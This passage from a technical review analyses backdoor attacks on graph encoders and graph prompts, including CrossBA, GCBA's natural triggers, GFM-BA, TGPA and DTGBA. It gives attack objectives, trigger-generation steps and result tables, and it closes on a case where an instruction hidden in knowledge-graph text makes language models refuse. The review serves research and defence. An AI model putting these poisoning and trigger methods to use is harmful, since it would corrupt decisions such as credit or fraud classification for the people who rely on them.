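The theorem requires a prompt that aligns triggered graphs. A separate proposition is meant to show that a helpful prompt exists, but it concerns the similarity between $G_s$ and $G_u \otimes P$, neither of which contains a trigger.

Suppose, for example, that a clean pretraining graph has the embedding (1, 0) and a clean user graph has (0, 1). A prompt that adds (1, −1) to the user's embeddings aligns the two perfectly. Suppose also that the backdoor already maps both graphs to (−1, 0) when they carry the trigger. The same prompt then moves the user's triggered graph to (0, −1), and its similarity to the triggered pretraining graph falls from 1 to 0. Real prompts don't simply add a fixed vector to an embedding, but a proof has to rule out this kind of outcome.

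The proof of the proposition simplifies the encoder to a linear one, so the trigger adds nearly the same vector to every graph, and a prompt that aligned the clean graphs would nearly align the triggered ones too. But this simplification removes most of what makes a backdoor possible, because a linear encoder can't map different graphs to the same embedding unless the trigger's contribution is large enough to outweigh everything else. The encoders in the experiments use attention and nonlinear functions.

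The proposition also doesn't guarantee good alignment. It turns the search for a prompt into a least-squares problem, which always has a best solution, but that solution may still align the graphs badly. Users don't solve this problem anyway, because someone who downloads an encoder usually has no pretraining graphs to align with. They instead train the prompt to get the right labels on a few examples, and a prompt that does this well may leave the two sets of graphs quite far apart.

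### What the experiments say about prompts

A researcher could easily test the claim by training a classifier with and without a prompt, using the same backdoored encoder and labels, and comparing the attack success rates. Lyu and colleagues don't report this comparison. Every result for CrossBA involves a prompt, so the results don't show what the prompt adds.

They did vary the number of prompt tokens for All-in-One on CiteSeer. The ASR hardly changed and stayed above 90% in all five kinds of mismatch. This is weak evidence against the claim that prompts spread the backdoor, since more tokens should then raise the ASR. But the ASR was already so close to 100% that any increase would have been hard to see, so a useful test would need a weaker backdoor.

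The adapted GCBA attacks are fairly weak, and their success varies with the prompt method. In the cross-class tests on Cora with the graph attention network, they reached 100% success with All-in-One but only 3% and 7% with GraphPrompt. The encoders for these two methods were also pretrained differently, so the prompt method may not be responsible for the difference.

A backdoor doesn't need prompts to reach the user's task. GCBA crafting had attack success rates of 70% to 100% in its original tests, where users trained ordinary classifiers without prompts. The CrossBA experiments support the more modest conclusion that these prompt methods don't remove the backdoor, so users can't rely on learning their own prompt to protect them.

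Lyu and colleagues also claim that optimising the trigger should help the backdoor transfer, and this time they ran an ablation. Using a fixed trigger and target embedding lowered the ASR, as did leaving out $L_{\text{keep}}$ or $L_{\text{feat}}$. In the cross-task tests with GraphPrompt, each of these changes reduced it from 90% to below 20%. But they measured this with a defence that prunes suspicious edges, so a fixed trigger may have done worse only because it was easier to prune. The number of trigger nodes mattered less, and the ASR stayed above 80% for every size they tried.

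### A class the attacker cannot choose

CrossBA's main limit is that the attacker can't choose the label. The attack uses no information about the user's classes, and its loss doesn't favour any of them.

The label may also differ between users. If two lenders download the same encoder and train their own prompts on their own customers, one lender's model might classify the target embedding as "high credit" and the other's as "low credit". The attacker can learn which label the trigger produces by attaching it to an account and watching the decision, but can't change that label. The attacker could still use a trigger that produces "low credit" to harm a rival.

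The limit matters less to an attacker who only needs to avoid one label. For example, an attacker hiding fraudulent accounts from a classifier with five harmless categories and one fraudulent category succeeds if the accounts get any of the five harmless labels. With only two classes, the attacker has a roughly even chance of getting the useful label.

Planting several triggers might improve the odds. If each of ten triggers were independently assigned to one of seven classes at random, the chance that at least one reached the desired class would be $1 - (6/7)^{10}$, or about 79%. CrossBA doesn't try this, and its triggers might not be independent, because the push away from clean graphs could send several of them to the same region and therefore to the same class.

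The attack by Lin, Gao and colleagues on graphs with text lets the attacker control the label, but the attacker has to know at least one class the user will have. CrossBA doesn't require this knowledge, but it works only if the user adopts the attacker's encoder. Liu and Li point out that most earlier attacks on graph models also depend on supplying a poisoned model and don't transfer to other ways of attacking.

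## Triggers that work on an unmodified encoder

An attacker who retrains someone else's published encoder leaves evidence, because the altered file no longer matches the developer's checksum. GCBA's third attack, the natural backdoor, avoids this by searching for a trigger that already works on the unmodified encoder.

Zhang and colleagues keep the backdoor loss of the crafting attack but adjust only the trigger's flip numbers $\phi$:

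$$\min_{\phi} \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \in C,\; r \in R}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(f(v \oplus t_\phi),\, f(r)\big)$$

As before, $C$ is a set of arbitrary unlabelled nodes and $R$ is a few nodes of the target class. This attack drops the term that kept clean nodes in place, because the encoder $f$ never changes and so clean accuracy can't fall. The attacker still needs to read the encoder's weights, because the trigger search uses gradients computed through them. The trigger's default feature budget is 0.15, or about 215 words on Cora, compared with 14 words in the crafting attack.

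### Why a clean encoder has triggers

Chen, Peng and colleagues had already found such triggers for GNNs trained with labels. The simplest method in Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022), *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, ignores the network's nonlinear functions. What remains is a weighted sum over a node's neighbourhood, in which word $i$ adds a fixed amount $w_{i,c}$ to the score of class $c$. For a target class $t$, the attacker calculates

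$$\delta_i = \sum_c (w_{i,c} - w_{i,t})$$

and gives the trigger node the words with the lowest values, which favour the target most. The victim doesn't appear in the formula, so one trigger serves for every node.

Suppose a model averages over a paper, its neighbours and the trigger. Each security word adds 3 to the security score minus the systems score, and each systems word subtracts 3. A systems paper and its three neighbours each contain one systems word, for a total of −12. A trigger with five security words adds 15 and changes the prediction. If the paper had 40 such neighbours, the trigger would need 42 security words.

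An average Cora paper has about four neighbours, and together the five papers contain roughly 90 words. A trigger with 215 extra words can easily outweigh them, unless the encoder first normalises each node's features. The natural backdoor may therefore need little "hidden logic" beyond a GNN's ordinary tendency to rely on neighbours' features when representing a node.

### How well the search works

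The table gives the ASR of the natural backdoor, with the flipping rate in brackets.

| Dataset | GRACE | GCA | CCA-SSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.5% (98.3%) | 98.7% (98.5%) | 94.5% (94.0%) |
| CiteSeer | 97.2% (97.1%) | 81.6% (80.8%) | 82.0% (81.3%) |
| DBLP | 98.6% (92.3%) | 100% (100%) | 99.5% (96.2%) |
| BlogCatalog | 86.5% (82.6%) | 64.5% (57.8%) | 78.2% (72.0%) |
| Flickr | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 99.0% (98.6%) |

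With GRACE on Cora, this slightly beats the crafting attack, which reached 96.3% and lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. The main remaining reason to retrain the encoder is to make a much smaller trigger work.

BlogCatalog is the hardest dataset to attack. Density doesn't seem to explain this, since BlogCatalog users have 66 neighbours on average and Flickr users have 63, yet the attack hardly ever fails on Flickr. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the number of neighbours on 155 BlogCatalog users. All 13 failures had at least 40 neighbours, but so did 143 of the users tested. If failures were unrelated to the number of neighbours, all 13 would still have at least 40 about a third of the time. None of the users had fewer than 20 neighbours, so the test provides little evidence about density.

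As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues adapted the linear method of Chen and colleagues to work without labels, using clusters of embeddings in place of classes. With GRACE, it reached 85.3% on Cora but only 17.4% on CiteSeer. A few real examples of the target class seem to help a lot, perhaps because clusters don't reliably match the user's classes.

A trigger found for one encoder may not work on another. Across all datasets and pretraining methods, natural triggers transferred less well overall than poisoning or crafting triggers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the search fits a natural trigger closely to one encoder, whereas the other attacks also adapt the encoder to the trigger. On Cora, however, natural triggers had transfer ratios of 0.94 to 1.00, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 for the crafting attack, which uses much smaller triggers. The weaker overall result must therefore come from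 the other four datasets.

The attack also works on graph attention networks. With GRACE, the ASR was at least 99.8% on four datasets and 72.8% on Flickr. The rows for GCA and CCA-SSG are identical to those for the original architecture, so they add no evidence.

### Many targets instead of one class

The natural backdoor requires examples of the target class. GFM-BA, the attack by Luo and colleagues on graph foundation models, instead prepares many targets and chooses among them once the user's classifier is running:

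1. The attacker runs the pretraining graphs through the clean encoder and selects 500 node embeddings, called prototypes.
2. The attacker trains a generator to produce triggers that move any node's embedding to any chosen prototype.
3. After the user deploys the system, the attacker attaches triggers for different prototypes and watches the resulting labels.
4. The attacker keeps a prototype that produces the desired label and generates triggers for it from then on.

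Farthest point sampling selects the prototypes. It starts with one embedding and repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest selected embedding. For embeddings on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9, 10 and 20, starting at 0, it selects 20 and then 10, which gives one prototype from each cluster.

Luo and colleagues offer a proof that this sampling covers more classes when the classes are further apart. The result sounds plausible, but they claim in the proof that separation makes a new class more likely at *every* pick, which is false for two classes. If the two are widely separated, the second pick always finds the second class, so the third can't find a new one, as it sometimes does when they overlap. The proof also concerns the classes in the sampled data, whereas the user's dataset was held out of pretraining.

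It isn't clear that the sampling method matters much with 500 prototypes. Random sampling would miss a region containing 1% of the nodes only about 0.7% of the time. The ablation replaces the selected target with a random one, so it shows the value of choosing a target but doesn't compare farthest point sampling with random sampling.

The generator is a small neural network that receives the victim's features $x_v$ and a prototype $e_j$. It outputs one feature vector, $x_t$, for all three nodes of a fully connected trigger. Its loss is mainly

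$$-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(v \oplus t),\, e_j\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(x_v,\, x_t)$$

The first term moves the victim to the prototype, and the second, with $\alpha$ = 0.1, makes the trigger resemble the victim. Another term is meant to help the attack survive fine-tuning. Training takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics card. But the generator outputs arbitrary feature values, and a real attacker would still have to find a paper or account that has them.

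Luo and colleagues say that a few trial queries are enough but give no count. If the prototypes were divided evenly among seven classes, an attacker trying them in random order would need about seven queries on average. If only five of the 500 prototypes led to the desired class, the average would be about 84. An attacker might be able to make that many queries through fake accounts on a shopping site, but submitting 84 loan applications would probably attract attention.

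### What the chosen-label figures measure

Luo and colleagues tested GFM-BA on the same three foundation models and five datasets as CrossBA. Each cell gives GFM-BA's ASR when any fixed label counts as a success, then its ASR for a chosen label.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Photo | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCOPE | 100% / 90.4% | 100% / 89.1% | 100% / 100% | 93.2% / 84.5% | 94.4% / 78.5% |
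| SAMGPT | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.8% | 100% / 100% |
| MDGPT | 100% / 96.6% | 100% / 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 97.7% | 99.2% / 93.2% |

CrossBA, which retrains the encoder to send all triggered inputs to a single point, does far worse when the attacker has to choose the label. Its results on GCOPE show why:

| Dataset | Classes | Any fixed label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
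| Cora | 7 | 100% | 14.29% |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 100% | 16.67% |
| PubMed | 3 | 100% | 33.33% |
| Photo | 8 | 74.00% | 9.25% |
| Computers | 10 | 79.80% | 7.98% |

The last column equals the third divided by the number of classes. This also holds for the other two models and for the standard deviations. The chosen-label ASR is therefore an average over all the labels an attacker might want. No single CrossBA attacker on Cora would get a success rate of 14.29%, because the trigger always produces the same label.

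The exact division also suggests that Luo and colleagues calculated these figures instead of measuring them. On SAMGPT, CrossBA sent 95.24% of triggered Cora papers to one class. The rest went to other classes and should count as successes when those classes are the target. If each of the seven classes is the target in turn, over the same papers, the average must be one in seven, or 14.29%, whatever the trigger does. The reported figure is 13.61%, which is 95.24% divided by seven. The difference is small for CrossBA, but it makes the weaker baselines look much worse than they are. One adapted version of GCBA has a chosen-label ASR of 3.8% on Cora, where a trigger with no effect would score 14.3%.

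Averages may also hide GFM-BA's failures on particular labels. Its 78.5% average on Computers with GCOPE could mean that every label works fairly well, or that eight of the ten work 98% of the time and two almost never do. In the second case, an attacker who wants one of those two labels would almost always fail.

GFM-BA gives the attacker much more control than CrossBA. But it also has 500 targets and feedback from trial queries to the finished system, while CrossBA has one target and no feedback. A version of CrossBA with several triggers and the same trial queries would be a fairer comparison.

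### Backdoor or universal adversarial perturbation

Researchers have given different names to nearly the same operation. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as finding a backdoor that exists naturally in the encoder, and Luo and colleagues refer to a latent backdoor. In *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*, Dai, Zhu and Luo (2020) connected victim nodes to three nodes of the target class, attached six fake nodes to those three, and optimised the fake nodes' features against a trained GNN. They called this a universal adversarial attack, and its average success rate was about 83%. Two years later, Chen and colleagues called their single optimised node a "neighboring backdoor".

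The argument for calling these weaknesses backdoors is based on how the model behaves. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, list four conditions: the model must be accurate on clean inputs, the trigger must cause the intended error, the same trigger must work on most inputs, and a person must still classify the triggered input correctly. These conditions don't depend on who introduced the weakness, and the paper compares it to a software vulnerability, which is equally exploitable whether someone planted it or introduced it by mistake.

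Researchers found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, mostly image and text models. A patch covering 0.9% of a picture made one clean model assign 93.8% of test images to the target class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%.

The argument for calling these triggers "universal adversarial perturbations" is based on why they work. A planted trigger works because someone tampered with the data or the weights, and normally only the attacker knows it. With a clean encoder, anyone who can read the weights can search for a trigger. Comparing the attacked encoder with a clean one would show no effect of tampering, because they are the same encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) accordingly uses "adversarial examples" for attacks on public encoders by people who don't know the user's task, though those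 attacks seek any error rather than a chosen label.

GFM-BA doesn't fit either name perfectly, because its generator makes a different trigger for every node. Tao and colleagues accept triggers that vary with the input, as long as a fixed function produces them. Taken literally, this condition excludes very little, because a program that runs a new adversarial attack on each input is also a fixed function. GFM-BA is more limited than such a program, because its generator needs no new search for each victim.

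GFM-BA's name has already caused confusion. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) cites GFM-BA for the claim that backdoor attacks require poisoning or fine-tuning, but GFM-BA does neither. The paper's own attacks change the inputs of six unmodified foundation models. Two of these models compare each node with a written description of every class, so editing one description affects the scores of all nodes. For three of the six models, changes that an attacker could make to real inputs turned more than half of the correct predictions on at least one dataset into wrong ones.

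Kumar and Mishra use "universal adversarial perturbation" only for a single vector that they fitted on Cora and reused unchanged on other datasets. It removed 51% of the correct predictions on Cora but only 22% on PubMed, even though they applied it directly to embeddings, which a real attacker usually can't do. So a single perturbation doesn't automatically transfer to a new dataset, and GFM-BA's per-node triggers may be important to its success.

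### Three examples

Suppose a lender downloads an encoder from an honest developer, and an attacker has found a natural trigger for it. A matching checksum shows that nobody altered the file after publication, but the trigger still works. Nobody planted it, so "universal adversarial perturbation" describes the cause better than "backdoor" does. The checksum alone can't show which term applies, because it would also match if the developer had planted a CrossBA backdoor before publishing.

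In the second example, the attacker trains the encoder but leaves it clean, as GFM-BA assumes. Knowing the pretraining graphs helps the attacker choose prototypes, but an honest developer who ran the same training would have published an encoder with the same weakness, so the attacker has discovered the trigger rather than created it. "Backdoor" would be the better word if the attacker trained 20 clean encoders with different random starting weights and published the one with the most reliable triggers. Every training run would still be honest, but the attacker would have chosen the vulnerability. Luo and colleagues don't select encoders this way.

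Finally, someone who had no part in the training might download the released encoder and find a trigger. If it were the same trigger that the developer found in the second example, the encoder and the wrong loan decisions would also be the same.

The lender therefore can't use a name based on the attacker's history to predict what the encoder will do. All three examples meet the behavioural definition of a backdoor, but the word wrongly suggests that somebody planted it, so adding "unplanted" would help.

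### What changes for the defender

| Measure | Planted backdoor | Trigger for a clean encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the checksum | Helps if someone altered the file after publication | No help |
| Choose an honest developer with clean data | Helps | No help |
| Pretrain again from scratch on clean data | Helps | May defeat the old trigger, but the new encoder probably has others |
| Keep the weights private | Little help if the attacker already has the trigger | Makes the search harder |
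| Watch for repeated trial queries | Helps if the attacker needs to learn the label | Helps against GFM-BA, but GCBA needs no queries |
| Screen inputs for triggers | Can help | Can help |

STAG, the 2026 attack by Lin, Gao and colleagues on graphs with text, belongs in the first column. It had an ASR of at least 92.4% on three foundation models and four datasets, but it depends on a poisoned graph and a text encoder supplied by the attacker. Replacing both with clean versions should remove the backdoor. That defense doesn't help against a trigger that works on an unmodified encoder, because the encoder is already clean.

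Tools that look for planted backdoors may also miss unplanted ones. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 that Tao and colleagues identified. Retraining the models to resist such triggers removed the vulnerabilities studied and lowered accuracy by less than two points, but none of those models was a graph encoder.

Kumar and Mishra tried several ways to harden graph foundation models, and none withstood an attacker who knew about the defence. On GraphAny, one of the six models, standardising the internal representation reduced the share of correct predictions lost from 38% to 11%, but an attacker who adapted to this raised it to 39%.

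A test for unusual representations caught all attacked inputs on two models, with false alarms on 5% of clean inputs, but it caught only 8% of attacked inputs on a third model. When an attacker tried to evade the test on GraphAny, detection became less reliable, but the attack's success rate also fell from 37% to 12%. These attacks altered features, text and internal representations rather than attaching trigger nodes aimed at a chosen label, so the detection rates may not carry over to GCBA or GFM-BA.

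## Backdoored prompts for a frozen encoder

Someone who downloads a clean encoder still has to adapt it, and may get the prompt from another source. The attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and supplies the prompt, often with a task header. Lin and colleagues, who designed the TGPA attack, describe a malicious service provider that prepares both the prompt and the header for a customer. If the customer uses them to detect fraud in a transaction network, the system still catches ordinary fraud but misses fraudulent transactions that carry the trigger.

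This attacker can change very little. Lin and colleagues use 128-dimensional embeddings, so a GraphPrompt prompt in their setup is 128 numbers, and GraphPrompt's header has no weights. But the attacker knows the whole task and can read the frozen encoder.

### Why poisoning the header fails

The simplest approach is to leave the prompt clean and poison only the header. Lin and colleagues tried this with SBA, GTA and UGBA, three attacks made for supervised training. They trained a clean prompt and header, then retrained the header on data in which triggered nodes had the target label. With GraphPrompt, the results were poor:

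| Attack | Cora: ASR | Cora: clean accuracy | PubMed: ASR | PubMed: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.7% | – | 71.0% |
| SBA | 23.8% | 70.4% | 31.4% | 63.8% |
| GTA | 28.8% | 72.3% | 21.2% | 63.8% |
| UGBA | 28.9% | 72.2% | 17.3% | 70.4% |

On PubMed, none of the attacks reached even the 33% that random guessing would give.

Suppose, for example, that the frozen encoder gives security papers the embedding (1, 0, 0.1) and systems papers (0, 1, 0). A trigger changes a systems paper's embedding to (0, 1, 1), where the third coordinate is one that is near zero for ordinary papers. The triggered paper has a cosine similarity of 0.07 to GraphPrompt's average embedding for security and 0.71 to its average for systems, so GraphPrompt still classifies it as systems.

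If the attacker adds 20 triggered systems papers to 100 genuine security papers, the security average moves to about (0.83, 0.17, 0.25), but its similarity to the triggered paper rises only to 0.33. More poisoned papers would eventually change the prediction, but they would also move the security average towards ordinary systems papers. In real data, where classes overlap, this lowers accuracy. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that a header with few or no parameters tends to fit either the clean features or the trigger, but not both.

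The test may still understate how well older attacks work. GTA also optimises its triggers, and the natural triggers of Zhang and colleagues reached 94% to 99% on Cora with a clean encoder and classifier. GTA's 28.8% is hard to reconcile with that result unless the adapted version optimised its triggers poorly for this encoder.

### How a prompt can carry the backdoor

A prompt can make the encoder's existing response to a trigger matter more. In the example, suppose the attacker supplies the prompt vector (1, 1, 5), which GraphPrompt multiplies with every embedding:

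| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Security average | (1, 0, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| Systems average | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Triggered systems paper | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 5) |
| Its similarity to security | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Its similarity to systems | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The model now classifies the paper with the trigger as a security paper, while clean papers keep their classes. The header is the unaltered average of clean examples. The encoder already responded to the trigger, but that response did not change the predicted class without the prompt.

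TGPA looks for such a combination of prompt and trigger in five steps:

1. Train a clean prompt and header on the labelled nodes.
2. Feed each node's prompted embedding to a small neural network, the generator, which outputs the features and internal links of a seven-node trigger.
3. Hold the generator fixed and update the prompt and header five times, on clean nodes with their true labels and triggered nodes with the target label.
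4. Hold the prompt and header fixed and update the generator, so that more triggered nodes get the target label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results stop improving.

Lin and colleagues start from a clean prompt because training everything at once tended to raise either the attack success rate or the accuracy while lowering the other.

To write the objective, let $F_{p,q}(v)$ be the class probabilities for node $v$ with prompt $p$ and header $q$, and let $t_g(v)$ be the trigger that generator $g$ makes for it. $L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $P$ the poisoned nodes, $U$ the unlabelled nodes and $c$ the target class. The attacker solves

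$$\min_g \sum_{v \in U} \mathrm{CE}\big(F_{p^*,q^*}(v \oplus t_g(v)),\, c\big)$$

where the prompt and header are themselves the solution of

$$p^*, q^* = \arg\min_{p,q} \sum_{v \in L} \mathrm{CE}\big(F_{p,q}(v),\, y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in P} \mathrm{CE}\big(F_{p,q}(v \oplus t_g(v)),\, c\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the desired class. If a clean node gets 0.9 for its true class and a triggered node gets 0.2 for the target class, the two losses add up to 0.11 + 1.61 = 1.72. Lowering the clean node's probability to 0.85 and raising the triggered node's to 0.9 reduces the total to 0.27, so the attacker accepts slightly less confidence on clean nodes for much more on triggered ones. The full method also trains the prompt to tolerate small changes, so that the backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

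The attacker can poison as many nodes as they like, since the user receives only the prompt and header, not the poisoned graph. Lin and colleagues found that the ASR kept rising as they increased the share of poisoned nodes from 5% to 100%.

### Results for three prompt methods

The main tests use a graph convolutional network, a standard type of GNN, pretrained with SimGRACE. The "fixed trigger" column gives the ASR of a version that trains the prompt and header but attaches the same random subgraph to every node. The last column gives the best of the three header-only attacks.

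| Dataset and prompt method | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, TGPA | ASR, TGPA | ASR, fixed trigger | ASR, header only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphPrompt | 73.7% | 73.2% | 91.3% | 32.0% | 28.9% |
| Cora, All-in-One | 66.2% | 63.7% | 71.7% | 25.1% | 24.0% |
| Cora, GPPT | 74.4% | 74.4% | 81.9% | 53.2% | 47.4% |
| CiteSeer, GraphPrompt | 64.4% | 62.7% | 94.2% | 10.7% | 39.4% |
| CiteSeer, All-in-One | 62.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 49.0% | 28.0% |
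| CiteSeer, GPPT | 62.0% | 62.1% | 73.6% | 59.7% | 63.6% |
| PubMed, GraphPrompt | 71.0% | 70.4% | 88.3% | 21.5% | 31.4% |
| PubMed, All-in-One | 67.6% | 64.7% | 100% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| PubMed, GPPT | 78.1% | 78.1% | 70.8% | 51.4% | 50.2% |

TGPA always has the highest ASR and lowers accuracy by at most 2.9 points. Its advantage is largest with GraphPrompt and smallest with GPPT. On CiteSeer with GPPT, its ASR is only 10 points higher than that of a header-only attack. GPPT's task tokens act as both prompt and classifier, so poisoning only the header may give the attacker nearly as much control as TGPA does.

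The fixed-trigger results suggest that a malicious prompt does little without a good trigger. With GraphPrompt on Cora, training the prompt for a random subgraph gives an ASR of 32.0%, hardly better than poisoning the header. Lin and colleagues also tested the reverse by replacing the trained malicious prompt with a clean prompt plus fixed random noise. The ASR fell, but the noise may have caused some of the drop. A generator trained against an untouched clean prompt would be a more useful comparison, because the previous attacks on clean encoders show how much a good trigger can do alone.

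The All-in-One figures warrant some caution. All ten attack success rates for CiteSeer and PubMed, including those of the weaker attacks, are whole percentages. Averages over five runs and hundreds of test nodes would almost never all be whole numbers, so these results may come from a much smaller test. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often clean nodes already receive the target label.

The attack also works on other encoders. With a graph attention network or GraphSAGE, another common GNN, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 72.1% and 87.7% on Cora and PubMed. The attack also works when the encoder was pretrained on a different graph from the user's. With an encoder pretrained on PubMed and used on Cora or CiteSeer, the ASR was between 81.9% and 97.1% for GraphPrompt and GPPT.

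In all these tests, the attacker has considerable freedom over the trigger. The seven trigger nodes outnumber the neighbours of an average Cora paper. As in GFM-BA, the generator can also give them feature values that no real paper has. With GraphPrompt and All-in-One, the encoder sums the vectors of all nodes in the victim's neighbourhood, so the trigger nodes affect the result directly as well as through message passing.

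### Graphs with text

Setting arbitrary feature values is even less realistic when a language model computes the features from text, because an attacker can write a paper's abstract or a user's profile but can't set the resulting numbers one by one. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DTGBA, an attack on prompts in which the attacker works only with text and edges.

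Their main target is GraphCLIP, a graph foundation model with one encoder for graphs and another for text. It has no task header. Each class has a written description, and the model chooses the class whose description is closest to the node:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \mathrm{sim}\big(f_G(E,\, X + p),\; f_T(y)\big)$$

Here $f_G$ and $f_T$ are the frozen graph and text encoders, $E$ and $X$ are the edges and features of the node's neighbourhood, and $y$ is a class description. The prompt $p$ is a single vector that the model adds to every node's features.

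DTGBA changes the victim's text and attaches a small subgraph. The attacker makes the trigger as follows:

1. Ask a large language model to rewrite part of the victim's text so that it keeps its meaning but falls into the target class.
2. Search a text pool, a collection of real node texts sampled from the graph, for the closest matches to the rewritten victim. A small learned network first projects all of them into another space, where "close" can come to mean "useful for the attack".
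3. Use a second learned network to decide which of the selected trigger nodes to connect to each other.
4. Connect only the closest trigger node, called the bridge, to the victim.

For example, suppose the projected victim is (0.6, 0.8) and the pool contains three texts, represented by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarities to the victim are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.96. A two-node trigger uses the second and third texts, with the third as the bridge. Every trigger node has natural text because someone wrote it for another purpose.

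The training again has two levels. The prompt minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}(p) + \lambda L_{\text{bkd}}(g, p)$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the classification loss on clean nodes, $L_{\text{bkd}}$ is the loss for the target class on triggered nodes, and $g$ is the generator that selects nodes and edges. The generator minimises $L_{\text{bkd}}$ together with two other terms. One should push triggered embeddings away from clean ones, and the other keeps connected trigger nodes similar to each other and to the victim. As printed, the first term has the wrong sign and would make triggered and clean embeddings more alike, but this is probably a typing error.

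This training doesn't involve the language model that rewrites the text. Xue and colleagues replace a difficult search over words with a written instruction, which makes the attack much easier to prepare.

### Three trigger nodes or one

Xue and colleagues tested GraphCLIP on four graphs that were not in its pretraining data. Besides Cora and CiteSeer, they used WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science, and History, a network of history books sold on Amazon. These are the results with five labelled nodes per class:

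| Dataset | Accuracy, clean prompt | Three nodes: accuracy | Three nodes: ASR | One node: accuracy | One node: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.7% | 68.9% | 94.4% | 68.8% | 84.4% |
| CiteSeer | 71.8% | 69.7% | 93.9% | 69.4% | 79.1% |
| WikiCS | 71.4% | 68.3% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 77.6% |
| History | 48.4% | 48.5% | 98.3% | 48.9% | 72.0% |

The trigger node in the single-node version can be one that already exists, in which case the attacker only adds one edge and rewrites a sentence in the victim's text. With ten labelled nodes per class, this version's ASR on Cora rises to 88.4%. Xue and colleagues usually gave the backdoor loss less weight with one trigger node, to protect clean accuracy, which explains part of the difference between the results for one and three nodes.

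Three older trigger generators were adapted to train a prompt but could not choose trigger features. With three-node triggers, they had an ASR of 58% to 71% on Cora and CiteSeer and lowered clean accuracy by 14 to 32 points, which a user would notice. The generators worked well when Xue and colleagues let them optimise the features, so the frozen encoder was not the main obstacle for these attacks.

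The text trigger changes the meaning of a text more than its description suggests. The language model is instructed to keep the meaning while changing the class, and these goals usually conflict. In a worked example, the original abstract is about sequence alignment and the target class is case-based reasoning. The language model replaces a sentence about results with the false claim that the paper applies case-based reasoning. The rewritten texts score above 95% on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, in all the comparisons, but one false sentence in a long abstract hardly affects such a score.

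A model that relies on what the new sentence says is partly responding to false evidence instead of a hidden pattern. To measure this, Xue and colleagues trained a clean classifier on text alone. It put 39.0% of the rewritten Cora texts in the target class, compared with 9.1% on CiteSeer. False evidence could explain some of the attack's success on Cora, but hardly any on CiteSeer.

Most of the attack's success seems to come from the subgraph. With the best rewriting strategy, adding the text trigger raised the ASR by 1.7% on Cora and 3.4% on CiteSeer. Deleting unimportant words from the Cora texts made the attack slightly less effective. Xue and colleagues credit the text trigger with making a single node sufficient. They don't test whether the same triggers work with a clean prompt, so it is unclear how much the backdoored prompt contributes.

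### Prompts on unseen data and another model

A public prompt would be more dangerous if its backdoor worked on graphs the attacker had never seen. Xue and colleagues tested this by building the text pool, prompt and generator from one graph and using them to attack another. They used two citation networks and two networks of social media accounts, Twibot-20 and Cresci-15, where the task is to tell bots from people.

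| Prompt trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, DTGBA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | CiteSeer | 64.6% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| CiteSeer | Cora | 51.8% | 49.3% | 86.6% |
| Twibot-20 | Cresci-15 | 66.4% | 68.7% | 100% |
| Cresci-15 | Twibot-20 | 56.6% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

The attacker doesn't need the user's graph here, but does need to know the classes. Xue and colleagues regrouped a larger version of Cora so that its categories matched those of CiteSeer. The citation results are good evidence that the attack transfers within a field, since the attack success rate is far above chance for six classes.

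The bot results are harder to judge. Xue and colleagues dismiss the high attack success rates for two ordinary GNNs on Twibot-20 because the models are only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing between two classes. GraphCLIP's accuracy is only slightly higher, at 58.4%. Many bots may already be classified as human without a trigger, and a flipping rate would show how many of them the attack changed.

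The attack also transfers to G2P2, another model that combines text and graphs. G2P2 puts its prompt before the class name in the text encoder, so a malicious prompt changes the embeddings of the class descriptions instead of those of the nodes. DTGBA had an ASR of at least 99.7% on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, even with one trigger node. But UGBA reached 95.7% to 100% with similar or slightly lower accuracy, so text triggers add very little on this model.

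### Newer routes through text and prompts

Most work from 2026 studies other routes of attack. In *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) poison only the text of some training nodes and leave all edges unchanged. They replace the text or append a short phrase, and report very high success rates on three datasets. An attacker who can alter the training data may therefore not need a structural trigger.

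*BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that answer questions using a knowledge graph, a network of facts. In some of these systems, a GNN turns the relevant part of the graph into a "soft prompt", a vector that the language model takes as input along with the question. This prompt is different for every question, unlike those in TGPA and DTGBA.

Lyu, Han and colleagues first hid an instruction in the text for Cornell University, meant to make the model refuse questions about the university. Three systems that used only text refused, while two with soft prompts still answered correctly. When the researchers replaced one system's soft prompt with zeros or random numbers, that system also refused. The graph information apparently kept the model focused on the question, though this test covered only ten questions.

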